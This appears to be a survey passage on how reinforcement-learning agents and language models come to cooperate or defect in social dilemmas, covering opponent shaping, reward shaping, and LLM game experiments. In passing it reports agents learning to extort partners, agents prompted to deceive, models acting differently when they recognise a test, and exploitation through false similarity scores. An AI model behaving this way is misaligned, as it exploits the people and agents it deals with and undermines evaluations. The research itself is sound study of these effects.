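Researchers who simulate active-inference agents write the agents' models and preferences by hand. Reinforcement-learning agents learn more from experience. An agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. Its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, may be a short list of probabilities or a large neural network. The reward corresponds to the payoff in a game, and each agent usually receives only its own. Since the agents start without a strategy, a simulation can show which of a game's many equilibria they reach, if any.

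### Why two independent learners defect

Cross learning is one of the simplest rules. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let x be the probability that an agent cooperates. After each action, the agent moves that action's probability towards 1 by a fraction αu of the remaining distance, where u is the payoff it has just received and α is a small learning rate. If it cooperated, x rises by αu(1 − x). If it defected, x falls by αux. The first happens with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x, so the average change in x is

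αx(1 − x)(f_C − f_D),

where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs from cooperating and defecting.

This is the replicator equation, with one agent's probability of cooperating in place of a strategy's share of the population. Börgers and Sarin showed that the two processes become equivalent as the learning steps shrink, according to *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026). Several other reinforcement schemes lead to the same equation (*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, 2014). In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, f_D is always larger than f_C, so x drifts towards zero whatever the partner does.

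Repetition makes cooperation possible, but agents seldom learn to cooperate. Suppose an agent's partner responds only to the agent's last move, and δ is 0.96. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now, and the partner's cooperation in the next round raises it by 2. The agent therefore gains from cooperating only if doing so raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 1/(2 × 0.96), or about 0.52. If the partner's chances of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are random numbers between 0 and 1, this condition holds about 11 per cent of the time. Most agents therefore begin by learning to defect, and once both do so, neither has a reason to stop.

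Each learner treats the other as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that this assumption holds if the other's strategy is fixed and fails precisely when the other is also learning. He also lists a bias among noisy independent learners towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if another equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff. In a two-player game like the Stag Hunt, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. If a failed stag hunt yields 0 and hunting hare always yields 3, hunting hare is risk-dominant as long as a successful stag hunt yields less than 6.

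### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

An agent in a matrix game cooperates by choosing a single action. Overfishing a lake, by contrast, takes many actions, and a fishing crew has to learn how to fish as well as how much to take. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined sequential social dilemmas, in which whole policies count as cooperative or defecting. To check that a simulated world is such a dilemma, they train cooperative and defecting policies, pair them in every combination, and test whether the average rewards form a social dilemma.

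In the game Gathering, two agents on a grid collect apples worth 1 point each, which regrow after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Hitting the rival earns no points, but it leaves all the apples to the shooter while the rival is gone. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for a long time. They rarely fired when apples were plentiful.

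The size of the agents' neural networks had opposite effects in Gathering and in the hunting game, Wolfpack. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. They made agents more cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together is the harder skill. More capable learners may therefore cooperate more or less, depending on which behaviour is harder to learn.

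Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily in both games. Patience makes cooperation easier to sustain under grim trigger, but in Gathering it encourages agents to shoot rivals, because the extra apples gained by shooting come later.

### Shaping what the partner learns

An agent can also take account of how its own behaviour changes what its partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ by α∇₁V₁, a small step in the direction that raises V₁ fastest while θ₂ stays fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise the payoff it will get after its partner's next naive step. Its update is

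Δθ₁ = α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where η is the partner's learning rate. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in the partner's policy affect the agent's payoff, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. Together they push the agent towards behaviour that teaches its partner to be useful.

For example, suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability r after its partner cooperates and always defects after its partner defects, while agent 2 cooperates with probability y in every round. With the standard payoffs, their averages over a long match are V₁ = 2 + 2y − ry and V₂ = 2 + 2ry − y. A naive agent 1 lowers r, because rewarding its partner only lowers its own payoff. LOLA adds 2η(2 − r) to agent 1's gradient, −y. If η is 0.4, this eventually keeps r above ½, the level above which agent 2 gains by cooperating, and y rises to 1. But r then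 settles at ¾, where agent 1 gets 3.25 and agent 2 gets 2.5, so shaping has ended mutual defection but also produced mild extortion.

Foerster and colleagues had agents learn to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using strategies based on the last round and payoffs calculated exactly. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged 2.02 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 2.94, after adding 4 to the researchers' payoffs to match the standard ones. LOLA agents played tit for tat with a probability of 81.0 per cent, and naive learners with a probability of 20.8 per cent. The payoffs are clearer evidence than the tit for tat figures, because naive learners averaging 2.02 could rarely have cooperated with each other.

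The choice of learning rule can itself be treated as a game. The table gives an agent's average payoff in a separate test.

| Agent's learning rule | Partner learns naively | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.01 | 2.46 |
| LOLA | 2.72 | 2.96 |

LOLA is the better choice against either partner, so a self-interested developer would adopt it, and two developers who did so would both benefit. An agent that assumed its partner used LOLA, and tried to shape the partner's learning on that basis, earned only 2.83 against a LOLA agent. This suggests that developers would not be driven to build agents that anticipate each other ever more deeply, though the test covers only a few learning rules of the same kind.

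### What LOLA assumes about the partner

The calculation requires the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from the partner's behaviour in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate each other's parameters.

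LOLA is also inconsistent when both agents use it, because each assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, since each agent expects to shape its partner without having to adapt. LOLA's extra term can also push agents away from stable points where ordinary learners would settle. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes this to both agents pressing ahead because each expects the other to respond. Its remedy, as *LOQA* (2024) summarises it, mixes LOLA with a more stable method, while COLA looks for update rules that are consistent with each other.

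Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead, but earned little when they looked many steps ahead. The long-sighted agents had each been trying to extort the other rather than simply defecting. When one of their policies was paired with a new naive learner, it extorted that learner into unfair cooperation.

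Later methods avoid calculating the partner's learning step. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses one such method, Advantage Alignment, in which the agent adds a term to its estimate of how good an action is. The term multiplies how well past actions turned out for the agent by how good the current action is for the others. The agent therefore favours actions that help the others when it has done better than expected, and actions that hurt them when it has done worse. This resembles tit for tat, and the formula can be applied with more than two agents.

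### Learning across a series of games

COALA-PG, a method proposed by Meulemans and colleagues, needs no access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. An agent plays a series of games against a partner that updates its policy after each one. The agent remembers the whole series and updates its own policy only at the end, to raise its total reward over all the games. It can therefore learn that an action was worthwhile because it made the partner more cooperative three games later. A partner that learns from a large batch of parallel games hardly responds to any single action, so the method adds these small influences together instead of averaging them. Agents trained without this correction ended up defecting.

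The trained agents became extortioners against naive learners. When two of them then learned against each other, both became cooperative. These agents can revise their strategies, unlike the extortioners in evolutionary models. An agent facing an extortioner earns more by cooperating more, so each agent's extortion pushes the other towards cooperation.

Learning-aware agents came to cooperate only if the training group also contained naive learners. A group made up entirely of learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection in 32 runs. None of them changed its policy during a series, so none could observe that its own behaviour influenced what others learned. With naive partners, they could observe this influence and profit from extortion. The presence of other learning-aware agents then led them from extortion to cooperation. In the mixed group, unconditional defection by everyone was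 no longer a Nash equilibrium.

Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment in CleanUp-lite, in which two agents collect apples that grow faster when one of them cleans a river. Either agent can freeze the other for a few steps. Learning-aware agents left most of the cleaning to naive partners but shared it more equally with each other. The naive partners still earned more with them than with agents trained by the rival methods, because more apples grew and the agents froze each other less. An exploited agent can therefore do better than it would in ordinary conflict, as in the worked example, where the partner gets 2.5 instead of 2.

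### Inferring a partner during the game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas without the series of games or the separate naive learners. Half the games were against another learning agent, and half were against a partner with a fixed random strategy based on the last round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they faced. They had to infer it from the moves so far, much as a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

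The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training methods, with ten runs of each condition. The researchers then removed one part of the setup at a time. Agents defected without the random partners. They also defected if, at the start of each game, they received the fixed partner's strategy or a label identifying another learner.

It is surprising that extra information can destroy cooperation, given the results on programs that read each other's code. But the label revealed only that the partner was a learner, not what it would do. It also removed the need to adapt during the game, which Weis and colleagues consider essential to cooperation. They tested this explanation in stages. First, they trained an agent only against random partners, and it learned to find the best reply to each one within a game. They then trained a new agent against a frozen copy of the first, and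 it learned to extort that copy. When they trained two of these extortioners against each other, the two moved towards cooperation.

Weis and colleagues think this route could scale up because it requires only ordinary reinforcement learning and varied partners, both already common in the training of large models. The fixed length of 100 rounds is one reason for doubt, since the researchers rely on their small networks to treat the game as if it had no end. A more capable learner might discover which round is last and stop cooperating in it, which could unravel cooperation in the earlier rounds.

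### Changing the reward instead

All these agents are selfish. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, made agents averse to inequality by subtracting two penalties from each agent's own reward. The first, which they loosely call envy, is κ times the average amount by which others are ahead of the agent. The second, which they loosely call guilt, is μ times the average amount by which others are behind.

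In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, guilt lowers the payoff from exploiting a cooperator to 4 − 3μ, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if μ is above ⅓. The game then becomes a Stag Hunt, since defecting is still the better reply to a defector. Envy lowers the payoff of an exploited cooperator to 1 − 3κ, and it can support cooperation only if the agent has some way to punish.

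Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two simulated worlds where agents could fine each other. In Cleanup, no apples grow until an agent removes waste from the water supply. Ordinary learners failed to cooperate, but when all five agents had simulated guilt, two of them regularly cleaned. Simulated envy didn't help. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking too many can destroy a patch permanently. Guilt helped slightly in this world, while a single envious agent could protect the orchard by fining agents that picked too much.

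Each fine took 1 from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target, so the fines cancelled much of the benefit from the extra apples. Han, Duong and Perc's population models also show that cooperation can rise without an equal gain in welfare. The benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties, which suggests that guilt and envy worked partly as an early signal of harm that the agents would otherwise have discovered much later.

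Changing the reward can produce cooperation without a model of how partners learn, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to scale more easily to large groups. But their guilty agents were easy to exploit, and cooperation in Cleanup required the whole group to be guilty agents. Developers do have an incentive to adopt shaping, but its benefits for others depend on whether they can influence the shaping agent in return. People and simple programs that adjust by trial and error may resemble the naive learners more than the agents that ended up cooperating.

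### Partners the agents did not train with

Agents trained together can come to rely on each other's habits, so good results within a training group may be weak evidence of how they would treat other agents. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, held tournaments between separately designed learners. Their own entrant, DUOS, is a neural network that uses the record of each match to update the agent's policy. The record includes the agent's own payoffs and both agents' moves, but not the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule. In the matrix games, each pair played 128 series of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match.

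In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds by the end, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4 per cent. When DUOS instead used its final policy from the first match onwards, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds. The sequence of changes in DUOS's policy had therefore drawn the naive learner into cooperating. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds, and copies from different training runs did similarly well with each other.

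The table compares the four methods that entered every tournament. A score of 1 means the best result among all entrants in that game, and 0 the worst. M-FOS and SHAPER are earlier shaping methods. In Matching Pennies, one agent wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ.

| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Matching Pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
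| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

M-FOS was the best entrant in the Stag Hunt and the worst in Chicken. It and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, which give way, so both kept going straight and crashed into others that did the same. In Chicken, the naive learner beat all three shaping methods in the table. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a reconstruction of COALA-PG trained only to shape naive learners came last, which fits Meulemans and colleagues' claim that cooperation needs a mixed training group.

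These partners were only partly unfamiliar. DUOS had trained against naive learners, though slower ones, and all the entrants were learning programs in small two-player games. Language-model agents can also learn to exploit partners that are learning. In one game in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the shaping agent averaged 2.98 and its opponent 1.01.

### Seeds, settings and training partners

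Simulations are good for showing that an outcome is possible and isolating its causes. Weis and colleagues found that their selfish agents cooperated without any built-in reciprocity and stopped cooperating when the random partners were removed. It is harder to estimate how often such cooperation would arise elsewhere, because the researchers chose the world, the learning method and the partners.

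Repeating runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulation's chance events, addresses only part of this uncertainty. Meulemans and colleagues used five seeds for their neural-network experiments, and Weis and colleagues used ten. Lee and colleagues report an average score of 0.815 for DUOS over the five games, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.85, but the interval reflects only variation between seeds, not the choice of entrants. In the Chicken tournament, DUOS averaged 1.52 per round and came third when SHAPER was included, but averaged 1.81 and came first when it was excluded.

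An agent's training partners can matter more than its learning method. When M-FOS trained only against naive learners, it scored close to the bottom when playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. A version that gradually moved to training against another learner came close to full cooperation. Results also depend on technical details. M-FOS cooperated in its original tests, which used simple policies and exact payoffs, but the whole group defected when Meulemans and colleagues applied its learning rule to neural networks that learned from sampled games. The amount of random exploration can also change which equilibria are stable.

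Some published results are also hard to reproduce. Before their tournaments, Lee and colleagues ran each rival method with its authors' settings and compared the results with the published figures where they could. They left out Advantage Alignment and LOQA, which failed this check.

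## Experiments with language models in small games

The agents in the learning simulations begin without a strategy and acquire one from rewards. A language model already has tendencies from its training text, and its weights stay fixed while it plays. The experimenter describes the rules, payoffs and any earlier moves in a prompt, then reads the model's choice from its reply. A model can therefore play any game that can be described in words, but its choice may depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the payoffs.

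### Early tournaments and newer models

Akata and others posted an early study, *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, in 2023. According to a summary by Tewolde and colleagues, Fontana and others found that the models of that period forgave more and retaliated less than people do in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments like Axelrod's. Most began with 24 agents: two copies each of two language models and ten classic strategies, such as tit for tat and grim trigger. Every agent played every other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and strategies that scored well gained copies over five phases. The models' prompts listed the payoffs, up to 20 earlier moves and the chance that the match would end after each round, and included an instruction to maximise the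 total score. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash played in two tournaments, and the newer GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in the other five. The table shows how often the newer pair cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the probability of another round is at least ½, so cooperation can be an equilibrium in the first two rows but not in the third. Gemini's behaviour fits this, and in the third tournament it grew from 2 copies to 16 while GPT-4o mini died out. GPT-4o mini did not necessarily become more trusting, though, because about three quarters of all moves in such short matches are opening moves, when there is no earlier defection to punish.

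Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models reason strategically instead of repeating what they have read about the game. Gemini's change of behaviour is reasonable evidence for this, but the researchers ran each condition only once. The models' survival is weaker evidence, because in the tournament with the newer pair and a 25 per cent chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost any copies, including the one that moved at random.

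More recent models almost always defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Tewolde and colleagues found this for every model they tested except GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which cooperated about half the time. GPT-4o sometimes wrote that one action was better whatever the others did, and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Older models may therefore have sometimes cooperated because they played poorly.

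### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four companies. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials of a one-shot game.

| Models (without reasoning / with reasoning) | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
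|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o divide the public goods decision into steps. It contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered immediately, and in 33 per cent when it first worked through 15 steps.

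Groups of four then played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, whose contributions fell over the rounds. Tewolde reports that *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and others, also found that reasoning models become free-riders in repeated public goods games.

If the task is to maximise one's own payoff in a single round, defecting is correct and o1 outperforms GPT-4o. The ten-round result looks more like a failure, since the o1 groups earned less than a fifth of what the GPT-4o groups did. But Li and Shirado had told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so a selfish agent could reasonably have treated each round as the last.

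Reasoning may also change what a model takes its task to be. In one trial, the steps GPT-4o wrote for itself began with clarifying the objective and ended with ensuring self-interest. A model that adopts this goal will defect in a one-shot dilemma even if it understands that everyone would gain from cooperation.

GPT-4o's results in different studies support this second explanation. It contributed 96 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's public goods game but only about 20 per cent of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' version, although contributors got back half of each unit they gave in both. The groups had four members in one study and three in the other, but the difference in contributions is more likely due to Tewolde and colleagues instructing the model to maximise its own points and to reason before answering.

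Reasoning isn't necessary for defection either. DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 trials without it, and newer models also defected when Tewolde and colleagues tested them with reasoning switched off. The researchers speculate that companies now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. If these newer models defect because they are pursuing the payoff in their instructions, they should cooperate when the rules give cooperation the higher payoff.

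### CoopEval's comparison of four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested this prediction with six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models played four games, with and without each cooperation mechanism. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each standard payoff reduced by 1, and a three-player public goods game.

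The third game was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two agents each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, and the agent that named it also takes 2 from the other. If both name 5, either can gain by naming 4 instead, and the same reasoning continues down to 2. The fourth was a trust game, in which one agent decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10, but if the second keeps the returns, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

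Every possible combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. For repetition and reputation, the prompt showed the last three rounds, and the probability of another round was 0.8. This is above the highest grim-trigger threshold in the four games, 0.625, so grim trigger could sustain cooperation in all of them. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, the models voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

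In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average score | Lowest and highest model | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | −0.132 to 0.143 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.496 to 0.650 | 0.992 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.321 | 0.200 to 0.399 | not measured |
| Reputation (also earlier partners' records) | 0.227 | 0.089 to 0.315 | not measured |
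| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.243 to 0.868 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.450 to 1.138 | 0.999 |

A model can score above 1 with contracts because they transfer payoffs between agents. The reported margins of error are 0.141 for repetition and 0.082 for mediation, so the order of those two is uncertain. The gap between contracts and reputation is much larger than the margins.

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. They couldn't do this for reputation, because partners change every round and a model has no separate score against each opponent. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the surviving models cooperated almost all the time.

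This suggests that competition between models need not destroy cooperation if the rules reward cooperating. However, selection acted only on six existing models, none of them built to exploit the others. In evolutionary models, adding a single new strategy can greatly change how much a population cooperates.

### Why equal guarantees led to unequal results

Tewolde and colleagues had proved that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium. Tewolde suggests that the scores differ because some mechanisms are easier to understand than others. A contract states how the payoffs change, and with a mediator, an agent's final decision is only whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to work out what a partner's history means and how future partners will interpret its own. Uncertainty about other players appeared in 58 per cent of the models' written justifications under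 reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. Adding the records of earlier partners lowered the score, although the theorem relies on those records.

The voting stage probably helped mediation and contracts too. A group needs only one good proposal, and in most settings at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. A model that designs poor contracts can still vote for a good one, whereas in a repeated game it has to find a good strategy by itself. Mediation scored lower than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The difference disappeared after selection reduced the influence of weak models.

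Agents that rely on reputation also need to agree on how to read a record. Under the standing rule, for instance, defecting against a cheat doesn't count as cheating. The experiment gave the models no such rule. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma with reputation, the models cooperated less when future rounds were more likely, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

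Tewolde points out that the experiment compared one or two versions of each mechanism. A reputation system with a stated norm might do considerably better.

### The same game in other units and languages

CoopEval's models responded to incentives, but a consistent payoff maximiser would also make the same choices if every payoff were multiplied by the same positive number. Han and colleagues tested this with five models, each playing against itself in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, and stated the number of rounds. They multiplied the penalties by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, and wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each prompt also described the model as either cooperative or selfish. The 10,000 games produced 200,000 decisions.

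| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any of the ten scales | Highest cooperation rate at any of the ten scales |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Each model's cooperation varied with scale by more than chance would explain. Cooperation often rose in some models while it fell in others, so the average across models varied by only 15 percentage points. Within each model, the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. The wording of the prompts could also have caused this difference, because the Chinese and Arabic versions listed penalties but told the model to maximise a reward.

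At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. For Gemini the difference was 46 percentage points, but at larger scales it cooperated 22 points more when described as cooperative. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when described as selfish at every scale.

Han and colleagues don't identify a cause. The models may sometimes have confused penalties with rewards. If an agent treats penalties as points to collect, the option that counts as cooperation earns more whatever the partner does, so a selfish agent should choose it. This would explain the direction of the effect, but not why it depends on scale. Han and colleagues' checks confirmed that the program scored the moves correctly, but they didn't establish that the models understood the game.

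### Programs that models write for one another to read

A model can also write a program that plays for it and that the other side can inspect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tests whether models can understand such programs. Twelve models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. It was still right 84.2 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not just recognising famous names. But it misjudged about one program in eight, and proof-based programs require certainty.

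In the main experiment, two agents running on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program, saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new one, for ten versions in all. Each program played ten rounds and could read its current opponent's code. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

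Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In simulated selection on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on where it started. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

These results provide little evidence about program equilibrium, in which reading code makes cooperation possible even in a single round. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time, and many resembled tit for tat. Cooperation there seems to have depended mainly on the game being repeated for ten rounds. Kimi K2's training text probably also contained many examples of tit for tat.

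### Cooperation based on a similarity score

Agents that run on the same model may make the same choices, which could give them a reason to cooperate even in a single round. Suppose that if one agent switches its action, its partner makes the same switch with probability b. With the standard payoffs, an agent that switches from mutual defection to cooperation expects 3b + 1(1 − b) = 1 + 2b, compared with 2 for not switching. An agent that switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects 2b + 4(1 − b) = 4 − 2b, compared with 3 for not switching. If b is above ½, mutual cooperation is therefore stable and mutual defection isn't. This argument requires an agent to treat its own choice as evidence of its partner's, so an agent that considers only what its choice causes will still defect.

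*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models by telling them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and recorded ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, with full cooperation starting at a score between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but not at all at the highest scores.

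The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included tests of moral judgement and scientific knowledge, die rolls, and coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the source was random. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored random scores, though when the score was 100 per cent, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds of the time. In the first experiment, three models had cooperated even when they were told that a similarity score existed but wasn't available.

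Genuine similarity scores produced different results depending on who calculated them. When the researchers measured how often two models gave the same answers on a very difficult exam, the scores were low and the models achieved 1.6 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. When the models judged their similarity from each other's answers and explanations on the same exam, they achieved 62 per cent. The models' behaviour on the exam was the same in both cases, so the extra cooperation came from generous judgements. A dishonest agent could exploit this by supplying a false score.

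### Whether more tests of this kind would help

Experiments like these have several weaknesses as evidence about deployed agents. The Prisoner's Dilemma appears throughout models' training text, and it was the game in which CoopEval's models did best. The results on payoff scale show that wording can matter as much as incentives. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a table of Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs is easy to recognise. The stakes are also only numbers in a prompt, so multiplying a penalty by 1,000 doesn't show how a model would act if its user could lose a thousand times as much money.

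Some researchers therefore argue that another round of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments is unlikely to help. They add that cooperation can be falsely reassuring if it comes from a lack of skill, as with GPT-4o's random choices. They would rather measure separate properties of agents, such as whether a model keeps a promise that has become disadvantageous or can predict how others will respond. Researchers can test each property with many tasks, including some that don't look like tests, and then study how it affects interactions. They would use whole games mainly to check the resulting predictions.

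Tewolde's case for CoopEval suggests that comparing mechanisms is useful even if only the differences between them, and not the absolute level of cooperation, carry over to real deployments. The designer of a platform often can't choose or retrain the agents that use it, so it helps to know which rules work best for a given set of agents. The differences may not carry over fully either, because each mechanism needs its own explanation in the prompt, and a clearer explanation could raise a mechanism's score. Tewolde treats the ranking as a starting point and plans tests with deceptive opponents, richer settings and people whom collusion could harm.

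The reply seems persuasive for comparing rules, but much less so for predicting what a particular model will do with a customer's money. Small games can also reveal specific faults, such as a model that relies on a similarity score based on coin tosses. Developers can look for this fault in other settings, though nobody yet knows how often a deployed agent would encounter such a score.

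## Experiments with populations of language models

In a two-player game, a language model can respond directly to a partner that defects, but in a larger group, an agent that stops cooperating hurts every other member, including those that cooperated. The group's membership can also change as users copy agents that do well and drop the others. Models that cooperate in a group may be responding to the people or programs around them, or they may be models that would cooperate in any group, and selection can favour either type.

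### The collective-risk dilemma

In a collective-risk dilemma, the members of a group pay into a fund to prevent a disaster that might not happen even if they paid nothing. Manfred Milinski and others introduced the game in 2008 to study cooperation on climate change. In the version that Huynh and colleagues gave to language models, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays in 0, 2 or 4 units. If the fund reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose it all with probability p. Splitting the target equally costs each player 20 units, or 2 per round.

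Suppose all six pay 20. A player who switches to paying nothing makes the group miss its target, and expects to keep 40(1 − p). Paying is at least as good if 20 ≥ 40(1 − p), so the equal split is an equilibrium only when p is ½ or more. Below that, the group does best if nobody pays. At p = 0.1, each player then expects 36 instead of 20. If nobody pays at p = 0.9, each expects only 4, but this is still an equilibrium because no player can raise 120 alone. The game then resembles a Stag Hunt. We can't tell from the theory whether a group will succeed at high risk, but it does imply that selfish agents should pay less when the risk is low. When people played the original game, half of the groups met the target at p = 0.9, but no group did at p = 0.1.

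### Contributions that ignore the risk

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models, at ten games per condition. They began with groups of six copies of one model, at 11 risk levels from 0 to 1. A group that always chose the better of paying nothing and splitting equally would average 25.5 per player over those levels.

| Model | Average payment when the risk is zero | Games that reached the target | Average expected payoff |
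|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

At zero risk, paying costs the player and helps nobody, yet four of the five models paid about as much as at other risk levels. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk and roughly its fair share at every positive level. A strong aversion to losing everything could explain paying at p = 0.1, but not at zero risk.

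The models behaved very differently in ways the success rates don't show. Grok's groups reached the target early and kept contributing. Qwen's copies contributed 2 round after round, but almost all of them contributed nothing in the last round, so the group narrowly missed the target.

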